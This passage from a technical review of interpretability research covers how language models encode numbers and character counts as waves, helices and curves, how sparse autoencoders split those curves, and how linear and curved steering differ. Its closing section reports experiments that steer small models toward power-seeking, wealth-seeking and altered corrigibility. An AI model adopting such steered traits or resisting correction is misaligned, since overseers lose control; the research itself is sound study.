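Training sets the size A, frequency f and phase φ of each wave, and the weights w that read its strength from the activation h. Each term wⱼ·h is an ordinary linear probe. The activations are therefore still linearly readable, but the probes precisely recover only a set of waves in the number, and the exact value comes from comparing them.

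Sinusoidal probes identified the exact number over 90% of the time in most layers of six models when tested on numbers left out of the fitting. A linear probe would need an R² of about 0.999999 to match this, so the low precision of the linear probes used by Zhu and colleagues is weak evidence of how precisely the models represent numbers.

The waves are similar across most of a model's layers. A probe trained on all layers but one was close to 100% accurate on the layer left out, unless that was the first or last layer. Accuracy depended more on the training prompts. Probes trained on ordinary text about recipes, medicine, dates and mathematics also worked on bare arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work well on ordinary text. For numbers too long for one token, the probe could also recover the preceding group of digits from the activation at the last token,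 with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

Some evidence suggests that the precision of the waves also affects calculation. In the smallest Llama 3 model, Kadlčík and colleagues found four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999) that their sinusoidal probe decoded incorrectly from the token vectors. When they adjusted these vectors until the probe decoded them correctly, the model's error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The ACL paper steered activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer whenever a model was about to give a wrong one, which corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. Those figures use the best steering strength for each layer and operation. The method also has to be given the correct answer, so it shows that later layers can use the wave pattern but does not make the model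 better at working out the answer.

OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Kadlčík and colleagues found little wave structure in its token vectors, and their sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. Yet the model made errors on only 0.05% of additions, so it can evidently add well without waves in those vectors. It may build the waves in later layers or use another code.

### Where the periods come from

Round numbers appear in text more often than others, so the frequencies of number words follow a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. Any such pattern is a sum of waves that complete a whole number of cycles in ten steps, including waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at these periods in transformers, recurrent networks and simple word vectors. They found the same peaks in raw counts of how often each number appears in text.

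A peak therefore does not show that a model has organised numbers by their final digits. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a code that gives each number a single coordinate:

e(n) = A · (final digit of n) + B · (n without its final digit)

The strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers doesn't determine whether a linear classifier can read a number's final digit. Consider a code that places each number from 0 to 999 on a line, at A times its final digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits, so that 274 lies at 4A + 27B. If A is 5 and B is 0.03, the numbers ending in 4 lie between 20 and 23, and those ending in 5 lie between 25 and 28. A linear classifier, which here can only cut the line into ten stretches, identifies every final digit. If B is 31 instead, then 4, 14 and 24 lie at 20, 51 and 82, with numbers ending in other digits between them, and the best linear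 classifier gets only about 11% right. The waves are equally strong in both cases because their strength depends only on the average position of the numbers with each final digit, and changing B moves all ten averages by the same amount. If B is 50, the code becomes 5n, an evenly spaced number line, and a linear classifier can't read the final digit from that either.

In trained networks too, the token vectors for numbers can contain strong period-10 waves without letting a linear classifier identify a number's final digit. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of similar size on the same 10 billion tokens of text and scored how well a linear classifier identified the final digit, with 0 as chance and 100 as perfect. A transformer scored 85, while an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed at chance even though its period-10 waves were stronger. In the LSTM, numbers with the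 same final digit varied most along the directions that carried the waves, so the groups for different digits overlapped.

They also altered the transformer's training data to find out what makes the digits separable:

| Training data | Final-digit score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85.4 |
| No more than 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| No more than 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
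| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | about 0 |

The peaks were nearly identical in every case. So the frequencies of numbers are enough to produce them, but a model learns separable digits from the words and other numbers nearby.

Training on arithmetic alone can also produce these codes. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on additions of up to nine digits, with three digits per token, the models learned nearly perfect codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000 (plus any carry), so the task depends on remainders. When each number and each answer fitted in one token, the result depended on the optimiser and the random starting point, and the digits were not separable. Training on base-15 arithmetic produced codes for remainders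 after division by 3, 5 and 15, so the periods depend on the number base.

These findings do not undermine the helix in GPT-J, since Kantamneni and Tegmark used the spectrum only to choose candidate periods, which they then tested by patching. But the findings suggest that four periods are too few for some models. In Llama-3-8B, a linear classifier identified remainders after division by 3 almost perfectly, with a score of 99.8, and none of the four circles provides that information. In the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the score for remainders after division by 7 was 84.4.

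### Helices and logarithmic spacing

The line at the centre of the helix is evenly spaced, whereas AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli found that models space numbers roughly logarithmically. The two findings are compatible if the line uses log a instead of a, which would leave the circles unchanged, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test this version. In GPT-J, the first principal component was close to straight from 0 to 99, which suggests fairly even spacing over that range. The evidence for compression comes from other models and extends to 1,000 or beyond, past the break that Kantamneni and Tegmark found at 100.

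The measures also differ. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that distances between GPT-J's codes grew in proportion to the difference between two numbers from 0 to 9, but more slowly over the range 0 to 99. That slowing could be a sign of compression, but a period-100 circle would also cause it. If the components of a helix are at right angles and each circle has radius r, the distance D between the codes for a and a + k is given by:

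D² = k²·|v|² + the sum over T of 4r²·sin²(πk/T)

This distance depends on the difference k but not on a. In Cacioli's data, by contrast, distance depended strongly on where the numbers were in the range. The sample could explain some of that, because every number in it above 15 ended in zero. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 separate 1 from 2 but add nothing to the distance between 20 and 30. They would therefore make small numbers look more spread out even if the line were evenly spaced.

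This can't explain the results of AlQuabeh and colleagues, who averaged positions over bands of twenty or forty consecutive numbers. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 almost cancel out in such averages, so the reported compression must come from slower components. Comparing the distance from 1 to 11 with the distance from 81 to 91, in the same model and layer, would show whether numbers are spaced evenly or logarithmically along the line, because all four circles contribute equally to both distances. The two distances are equal if the spacing is even, whereas a logarithmic line contributes about 20 times more to the first than to the second.

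## Curves through several dimensions: counting characters in a line

Language models learn from many texts with lines of limited width, such as old emails and court rulings. To predict where a line will break, a model needs to know how many characters the line already contains. This count, which isn't cyclic, isn't written in the text, so the model has to work it out from tokens of varying length. In a study first published in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, keeps the count.

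Gurnee and colleagues' main example is a passage with lines of at most 50 characters. Its last line has reached 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum", followed by a full stop. With the space before it, that takes ten characters, so the model should break the line. To do this, it has to combine the current count with the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word. For most of their measurements, they removed the line breaks from varied prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku predicted the new breaks with high probability by the third line.

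### Six dimensions for one count

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, that would mean a typical error of about five characters. A classifier with a separate output for each of the 150 counts also had a typical error of five. These scores are consistent with the count lying along an evenly spaced line.

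Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count and applied PCA to the 150 averages. If the averages lay on a straight line, one component would capture all their variance, but it took six to capture 95%. In the first three components, the averages trace a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three, a more complicated curve.

The first sign of the curve came from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that works on several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million features respond to the character count. Each is active over one range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and for most counts, two are active together. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Rebuilding the centroids from these ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near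 the features' vectors.

The stretches widen as the count grows, much as the smallest detectable difference grows with the size of a stimulus under Weber's law. The model builds the count from estimates of token length, so errors could accumulate along the line and blur the larger counts. The widening could therefore occur even if the code itself is not compressed.

Two interventions show that later layers use this part of the activation. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues set the leading components to zero at one early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break, and they compared it with removing random directions. In the second, they changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" passage from 42 to a chosen value c:

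new activation = old activation − centroid for 42 + centroid for c

They did this at three neighbouring early layers, for the last two tokens, and adjusted the earlier token's count to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is good evidence that the count in those six dimensions controls the behaviour, but it isn't evidence of curvature, because swapping centroids would work just as well if they lay on a straight line.

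### Resolution and vector length

The main explanation for the curve is that it helps the model distinguish nearby counts, such as 42 and 43 characters, since one character can decide whether a word fits. On a straight line, each step must be long enough to stand out from the noise. With 150 counts, either the largest count needs a very long vector, which normalisation would largely undo, or the steps become too small to read. Giving each count its own direction would separate them all but use 150 dimensions and lose their order.

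A curve through a few dimensions is a compromise. The table compares codes in which no vector is longer than 1. The six-dimensional code goes round one circle once, a second circle twice and a third circle three times, with the length shared equally among them:

| Code for 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.042 |
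| Three circles at different speeds | 6 | 0.090 |
| One direction per count | 150 | 1.41 |

Using six dimensions makes the steps nearly seven times as long as on the line, without lengthening the vectors. This gain comes from the faster waves. The circles put 150 next to 1, which a character count should avoid. Haiku's curve is open, and an open curve can also use the faster waves.

### Where the ripples come from

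The faster waves have a side effect, which Gurnee and colleagues explain with a toy model. Suppose 150 vectors stand for points around a circle, and each should be similar to its neighbours and at right angles to all the others. In 150 dimensions this is easy. Now keep only the five dimensions that best preserve the pattern. If each vector was originally similar only to its very closest neighbours, the cosine similarity between vectors k steps apart becomes:

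similarity = (1 + 2·cos θ + 2·cos 2θ) / 5, where θ = 2πk/150

The similarity falls from 1 to 0 at 30 steps, but it can't stay at 0 because it is the sum of two waves and a constant. It drops to −0.25 at about 44 steps, returns to 0 at 60 and rises to 0.2 at 75. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing". The corresponding curve ripples, bending back and forth so that distant points partly align again.

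Haiku's centroids, the weights of the 150 count probes and the vectors of the ten features all have this pattern. From one early layer to the next, the similarity between neighbouring counts becomes more sharply peaked and the ringing grows, as the toy model predicts. Ripples also appeared in a simulation without PCA, in which each of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled the rest.

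Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled curves as optimal, but in their toy model this holds only for reproducing a pattern of similarity that they chose in advance. Ripples can also arise for other reasons. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives ripples for historical years from word co-occurrence, as it does for months, except that the years lie on an open curve. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this account to other symmetries, including a spherical arrangement of stars and other celestial objects. So ripples in a model's code for years don't show that the model needed fine resolution. Word co-occurrence is a less natural explanation for the character count, because no word stands for a position such as 42 characters into the line.

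Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn neuroscientists that the patterns PCA produces can mislead, because it optimises a statistical criterion that may not match the intuitive explanation. If similarity fades smoothly with distance, the principal components tend to be waves whatever produced the data, so a wavy plot alone is weak evidence of a special design. The ringing among the probe weights is somewhat better evidence because it is visible without projecting them onto principal components.

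Waves also explain how a linear probe can read such a bent curve. The *Symmetry* study points out that the best linear probe adds up waves to approximate a straight ramp, as a Fourier series does. Take an open curve whose six coordinates are cosines that complete half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half, and so on up to three cycles over the range. With equally common counts, only the cosines with an odd number of half cycles help the probe:

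R² = (96/π⁴) × (1 + 1/3⁴ + 1/5⁴) ≈ 0.9993

The first term is the score for a half circle, and the others come from the ripples. If Haiku's curve is roughly like this, bending barely lowers the probe's score, which is 0.985 rather than 1 mostly because of noise in the count.

### Building the curve from nearly straight pieces

Most of the count comes from attention heads in the first two layers. Each important head in the first layer puts all its attention on the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads it over recent tokens. For one head, this switch begins after about four tokens. Before that, the head's output points towards counts of 5 to 20. Once the switch is complete, the output points towards about 40, adjusted for whether the recent tokens are short or long.

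Such a head distinguishes counts only near the point where it switches, and its output is close to a straight line. Other heads switch at different points, and the sum of their outputs curves through several dimensions. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The curve therefore results partly from how the model counts, and it also increases resolution.

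Gurnee and colleagues used this account to design a kind of optical illusion for the model. Some of the heads also attend to @@, which marks positions in listings of code changes. When they inserted @@ into the "aluminum" passage without changing the line's length, some attention moved from the line break to @@, and the model no longer predicted a new line. They also tried 180 two-character strings, most of which had only a moderate effect. Strings that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to change the prediction more.

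### Comparing the count with the line width

The model can do little with a count of 42 until it compares that count with the line's width. Haiku represents widths on a second curve, at the line-break tokens. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call "boundary heads" compare the two curves.

An attention head applies one weight matrix to the activation at the current token and another to the activation at an earlier token. The larger the dot product of the results, the more the head attends to the earlier token. Before these transformations, the vectors for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After one boundary head's matrices transform them, the similarity is close to 1 where the count is slightly smaller than the width, so the head attends to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly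 full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

A single circle is enough to show how this works. Let the count i lie at angle a·i and the width w at angle a·w. If the head's weights turn the count by a further 5a, the dot product is:

cos(a·(i + 5 − w))

The dot product is largest when five characters remain, for any line width, as long as the range covers less than a full turn. On a curve with several waves, the weights have to rotate each wave by its own angle, which slides the whole curve along itself. This works for a curve made of waves, though not for every rippled curve. Haiku's curve is close to that form, since waves explained at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. Attention also multiplies two activations together, which an MLP can only approximate when it adds numbers by rotation.

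Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional code could not support this comparison. A head would multiply the count by the width, and the product would rise steadily without marking a threshold. But this assumes that the head has only those two numbers to work with. If the activations also contain a constant coordinate, the head can subtract:

(i, 1) · (1, −w) = i − w

This score rises to 0 as the line fills up, so a head could detect a nearly full line from two straight codes. It could not respond most strongly when five characters remain, because the score keeps rising until none are left. A head therefore doesn't need the extra dimensions to detect the boundary, but they let different heads respond most strongly at different distances from it.

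In Haiku, a single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The outputs of heads with other offsets change most over other ranges, and the sum of three heads' outputs is a fairly evenly spaced curve. Two components capture 92% of the variance for the characters remaining, while six capture 95% for the character count. The characters remaining may need fewer components because only distances below 40 matter. Zeroing the plane of these two components harmed predictions mainly at line breaks, and substituting centroids within it changed the model's decision about "aluminum".

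### A straight boundary for the final decision

Near the end of the network, a straight boundary is enough to compare the characters remaining in the line with the length of the next token. About 90% of the way through Haiku's layers, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining, i, and each token length, j, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and are only moderately curved. If both were perfectly straight and evenly spaced, one weighted sum of the coordinates would give i − j. The word fits if this is zero or more, and the line should break if it is negative. (The paper gives i − j ≥ 0 as the condition for breaking, which reverses the two cases.) In the "aluminum" passage, i − j is 8 − 10, or −2.

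When all the combinations are plotted in three dimensions, a plane separates those that need a line break from those that don't. On real text, the same plane gave an AUC of 0.91, which means it ranked a randomly chosen place with a line break above one without 91% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word, because the researchers labelled each case with the word that actually followed. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from substitutions at earlier stages, because it shows that a plane could be used to make the decision but not that the model uses that plane.

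The straighter codes fit the resolution argument, which predicts less bending for 15 values than for 150. But a threshold on i − j can't be the whole method, because the model must also account for several possible next words and for words that span several tokens.

### Other models and other ordered quantities

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the character count in seven open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters and tested whether the models predicted the breaks. They then fitted linear probes at every layer and applied PCA to the centroids at the layer with the best probe:

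| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 0.74 | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 79% |

Apart from GPT-2, the models had smooth curves with the counts in order. The curves usually needed about three dimensions, and the count was most readable in layers 3 to 18, whereas Haiku's curve needed six dimensions and its count was most readable in the first two layers. A model's probe score was not closely related to how well it predicted line breaks. The two Pythia models had almost the same probe score, but the larger one predicted far more breaks. Gemma-3-4B had a probe score of only 0.49, although models in its family predicted 64 to 75% of the breaks.

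These results show the curve in other models but not the rest of Haiku's mechanism, because Sinii and Balagansky did not substitute centroids or look for boundary heads. Every line also had the same maximum width, so the character count and the number of characters remaining always added up to the same total. A probe or curve for one would therefore look just like one for the other.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested whether similar curves appear for other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B:

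| Quantity | Values | Components usually needed for 90% of centroid variance | Best probe on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Column in a table | 0–8 | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Indentation of Python code | 0–5 | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Row in a table | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Order of magnitude of a number | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² 0.54–0.69 |

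They describe the codes for bracket depth and table column as one-dimensional curves like the one in Haiku. Haiku's curve is one-dimensional in the sense that a single number gives the position along it, but the curve bends through six dimensions. The codes for bracket depth and table column are one-dimensional in a different sense, because one principal component holds over 90% of the variance and the centroids therefore lie close to a straight line. This makes the two results closer to counterexamples to the Haiku finding than to replications of it.

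Bracket depth may not be encoded even along a line. In Gemma-2-2B, the centroids for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction and only depth 0 is clearly separate, so the first component may do little more than separate text outside brackets from text inside them. The table columns are a clearer case of a nearly straight code, but they have only nine values, so by the resolution argument their code needs little curvature. In larger tables, Gurnee and colleagues found ringing and rippled curves for both rows and columns in Haiku. The difference could come from the size of the tables or from the models.

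Bassi and Tomar suggest instead that a quantity has a simple code when the model can compute it from the current token, and a more complex one when the model must combine several positions. Table columns fit this explanation poorly, because a separator looks the same in every column and the model has to count the earlier separators. Five quantities are too few to tell whether range or ease of computation is the better explanation.

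They also measured how much each attention head's query weights rearrange the distances between centroids. Some heads in Qwen3-4B rearranged the levels of indentation strongly but kept them in order, as Haiku's boundary heads do with the count. The heads that rearranged orders of magnitude most strongly did not keep them in order. The measure involves only one set of centroids, so it can't show that a head aligns one quantity with another. In a further test, they swapped the first three components between tokens with different values. For table columns in Qwen3-4B, this cut the probe's accuracy from 86% to 21%, while swapping random directions hardly changed it. This confirms that the probe relies on those components, but they did not test whether the swap changed the model's own output.

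*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found ordered, low-dimensional codes for three sets of words in a pretrained model. Each set had its own subspace, and size adjectives were the most clearly ordered. Low-dimensional codes for ordered values therefore seem common, but the evidence that they bend strongly through several dimensions is best for values with a wide range.

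### How sparse features break up a curve

Haiku's ten count features usefully describe the curve, but a list of features does not show that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues at first saw dozens of features vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after measuring when each was active in text with known line widths. Sinii and Balagansky likewise found that automatically written descriptions of features often left out the features' connection with position.

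*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can represent a curve. The dictionary captures the curve if a small, fixed group of features spans the curve's dimensions and can rebuild every point on it, and tiles the curve if different features cover different stretches. Features that tile a curve may overlap little, or many redundant features may cover the same stretches, which the paper calls dilution.

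They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many features it took to rebuild the curves for quantities such as temperature, colour and year. The rebuilt curves kept improving well after the number of features had passed the number of dimensions each curve occupies, so the autoencoders spread each curve over more features than it has dimensions. Some of the year features responded to a single final digit, and so were active every ten years, while others marked the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these features might find a detector for years ending in 7 and miss the timeline. Changing a single feature is also a poor way to change the year, because moving along its vector generally leads off the curve.

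Tiling a curve may also use up the dictionary's entries. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points around a circle. Larger dictionaries divided the circle into shorter arcs, because each division slightly reduced the training penalty. In one simulation, a single common curve took up so many entries that a dictionary of 100 million represented only 3 million distinct features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders soon stopped dividing the circle. Michaud and colleagues could not say which case is more typical of real networks.

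The character count is one real case where this runaway splitting did not happen. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found features with very similar ranges in all of them. There was still some splitting, with three features covering roughly the same counts. One was active at all line widths, another responded more strongly on wide lines, and the third responded more strongly near the line's end.

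If a dictionary has split a curve into several features, researchers can try to regroup them. In their search for circles, Engels and colleagues grouped features whose vectors point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that this method failed to separate the features for weekdays, colours and temperatures, but that grouping features by how their activity depends on one another worked well. Features that cover separate stretches of a curve are rarely active together, which is itself a sign that they belong to one quantity. The comparison was small, with only three features per quantity. Grouping by direction might have been enough for Haiku's character count, because its neighbouring features do point in similar directions.

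Another option is a block-sparse featurizer, which looks for whole subspaces from the start. It switches groups of directions on and off together, so one block can hold an entire curve. According to *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), the method recovers curves as single blocks, but some features split across several blocks, even in data with no correlations between features.

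Sparse features nevertheless led Gurnee and colleagues to the curve in Haiku. They had begun with one-dimensional linear probes and patching, and made little progress. They were probing for quantities that the model does not represent separately, and they did not expect it to represent the line width only at line breaks.

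## What linear interventions get wrong

Gurnee and colleagues changed Haiku's character count by replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another. Linear steering usually takes less work, because it adds the same vector to every activation regardless of its starting value. This works everywhere on an evenly spaced line, but on compressed and curved codes the effect depends on the starting value.

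### One vector on several codes

Take the vector that turns 10 into 20 and add it to the activations for 50 and 500:

| Code | Position of x | 50 becomes | 500 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | x | 60 | 510 |
| Square root | √x | 70 | 560 |
| Logarithmic | log x | 100 | 1,000 |
| Saturating | x/(x + 10) | the limit itself | a point past the limit |

On the logarithmic line, adding the vector doubles any number, because log x + log 2 = log 2x. Raising 500 by 10 would take a vector 35 times shorter. On the saturating line, adding the vector moves every starting value above 50 past the limit, to a point that doesn't represent any number. A test that counts any increase as a success would not distinguish the first three codes.

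On a circle, the same vector can even reverse the change. Place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1 and add the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to each of them:

| Start | Intended day | Nearest day | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | Wednesday | Wednesday | 1.58 |
| Wednesday | Thursday | Wednesday | 1.86 |
| Thursday | Friday | Thursday | 1.76 |
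| Friday | Saturday | Thursday | 1.32 |
| Saturday | Sunday | Friday | 0.63 |
| Sunday | Monday | Monday | 0.25 |

The vector gives the correct day from three starting days, leaves two unchanged and moves two backwards. At Friday it points directly backwards around the circle. Averaging the next-day steps over the whole week doesn't help, because the steps form a closed loop and add up to zero.

On a helix, a vector taken from one pair of numbers works better on other numbers for some step sizes than for others. The vector from 27 to 28 moves the period-2 component from −1 (odd) to 1 (even). Adding the same vector to 28 should give 29, but it moves that component to 3, even further from the value for odd numbers. The vector from 27 to 37 avoids this problem because numbers ten apart share their positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. But adding it to 77 gives 87 on the straight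 component and about 70 on the period-100 circle.

A straight path between two values on a circle also leaves the circle. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only 0.22 radii from the centre. Its distances to the seven days range from 0.81 to 1.22 radii, so it represents none of them clearly. If a later layer scores each day by a dot product, the differences between the days' scores are 22% of their usual size, and unrelated words may score higher than all seven.

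Even so, a flat circle would keep the days in order along this path. Tuesday and then Wednesday would each have the highest score for about 14% of the way, compared with a third each along the arc. If every day had its own direction, the halfway point would be half Monday and half Thursday, with no Tuesday or Wednesday component, and the model's answer would jump from Monday to Thursday. Real codes could behave either way, or somewhere in between.

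### Paths through weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, or how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. They reduced the layer 28 activations to 64 principal components and averaged them over all questions with the same answer. Then they drew a smooth curve through the averages in order, closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages. They drew a second curve the same way through the model's average output probabilities.

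Distances along the two curves matched closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and over 0.99 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

For each pair of values, they then moved the activation from one average to the other in 50 steps, once in a straight line and once along the curve. Along the curve, probability shifted steadily through the values in between. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that were not neighbours. Near the middle of that line, an unrelated token was sometimes more probable than any day, month, letter or age.

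To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they compared each output distribution p with the nearest distribution q on the output curve:

deviation = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢ·qᵢ)

This is zero when the two distributions are identical. The table gives the deviation accumulated over the whole path, together with the results of a reverse test:

| Quantity | Deviation, curved path | Deviation, straight path | Reverse test R², recovered path | Reverse test R², straight path |
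|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. Measured by R², the recovered paths followed the activation curve much more closely than straight lines did, although the search was not designed to keep them near it. This is good evidence that the curve's shape matters to the model's output and is not just a by-product of the fitting. But they searched only within 32 of the principal components they had used to fit the curve, so they could not have found a very different path outside those components. The recovered paths for age also matched the curve only moderately.

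The deviation scores are strong evidence against straight paths between distant values, but weaker evidence about the points between neighbours, because a path that passes through every average in turn will produce natural outputs near each one. Layer 28 is also close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead, they got step-like changes between weekdays.

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast with two-dimensional quantities. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long sequence of words from a random walk on the grid. They then fitted a surface to the activations. Moving along one coordinate of this surface changed the model's position in one dimension of the grid and left the other nearly unchanged, but steering in a straight line again produced jumps.

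They also trained a small video model to predict the next frame of a car driving out of a valley. Steering along a straight line between two positions produced frames with a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. The frames are better evidence than the position probabilities, because the researchers calculated those probabilities from distances to the average activations themselves.

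Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) got a different result on the four language tasks in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They used the instruction-trained version of the same model and found almost no difference between straight and curved paths. The deviations for the straight and curved paths, respectively, were 0.1014 and 0.1011 for weekdays, 0.1116 and 0.1152 for months, 0.0261 and 0.0232 for letters, and 0.1882 and 0.2076 for ages.

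But neither path controlled the model well in their experiment. Both paths end at the target's average activation, but even there the target was the model's top answer for only 29% of weekday pairs. For months, it was always the top answer, but with a probability of only 13%. The choice of path makes little difference if the intervention hardly changes the output. The result still shows that the advantage of curved paths depends on details of the set-up.

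### Moving a mean and widening the spread

Steering can also change a quantity the researcher meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The model had therefore inferred two graded quantities, the mean and the standard deviation. Varying either one traced a curve in the activations.

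Sarfati and colleagues took activations for a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and shifted them halfway from the centroid for a mean of 300 towards the centroid for a mean of 700. The mean of the model's predictions moved to about 500, as intended, but their standard deviation rose well above 100. When the researchers instead moved the activations along a curve through the centroids for the intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

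An obvious explanation is that the halfway activation makes the model predict a mixture of the two distributions. An equal mixture would have a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. But a network's last layers average scores, not probabilities. If the scores were exactly the logarithms of two normal curves with the same spread, averaging them would give:

−½·[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (2·100²) = −(x − 500)² / (2·100²) + constant

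This is a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, as the researchers wanted. Straight steering therefore does not have to widen the spread, so the widening must come from how the real model differs from this ideal.

The model's scores may depart from a normal curve in the tails. A normal curve with a mean of 300 gives 700 a log-probability 8 lower than that of 300. If the model's scores fell by only 5 over that distance, then after averaging, 300 would be 61% as probable as 500 instead of 14%. The distribution would be much wider, but a researcher who checked only the mean would still count the intervention as a success.

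Sarfati and colleagues also steered with the weights of their probes. Adding the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 again widened the spread. Changing direction smoothly from one probe to the next kept the spread near 100, but only for means between 300 and 500.

### Curved steering for behavioural traits

Weekdays and means have known values in a known order, which is rarely true of the properties people most want to steer. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried curved steering on properties such as power-seeking and rudeness. Their method uses a nonlinear version of PCA to convert an activation into new coordinates, which include squares or cubes of the old ones and products between them. It then adds a fixed vector in those coordinates, approximately converts the result back and restores what the conversion left out. A straight step in the new coordinates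 is a curved step in the activation space, whose length and direction depend on the starting point.

They compared it with adding the difference between two average activations in two small models. For the first four properties, the table gives the largest increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer to a two-option question, in percentage points. For the other four, it gives the increase in a score out of 100 that another language model assigned to free-form replies:

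| Property | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
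| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering did better than straight steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In free-form replies it did better in three, worse in four and the same in one, and straight steering was far ahead for humour and rudeness in Llama. Some of the multiple-choice gains may come from a weak baseline, since straight steering moved Phi's choices by less than 3 points even though it changed the tone of Phi's replies by 61 points or more.

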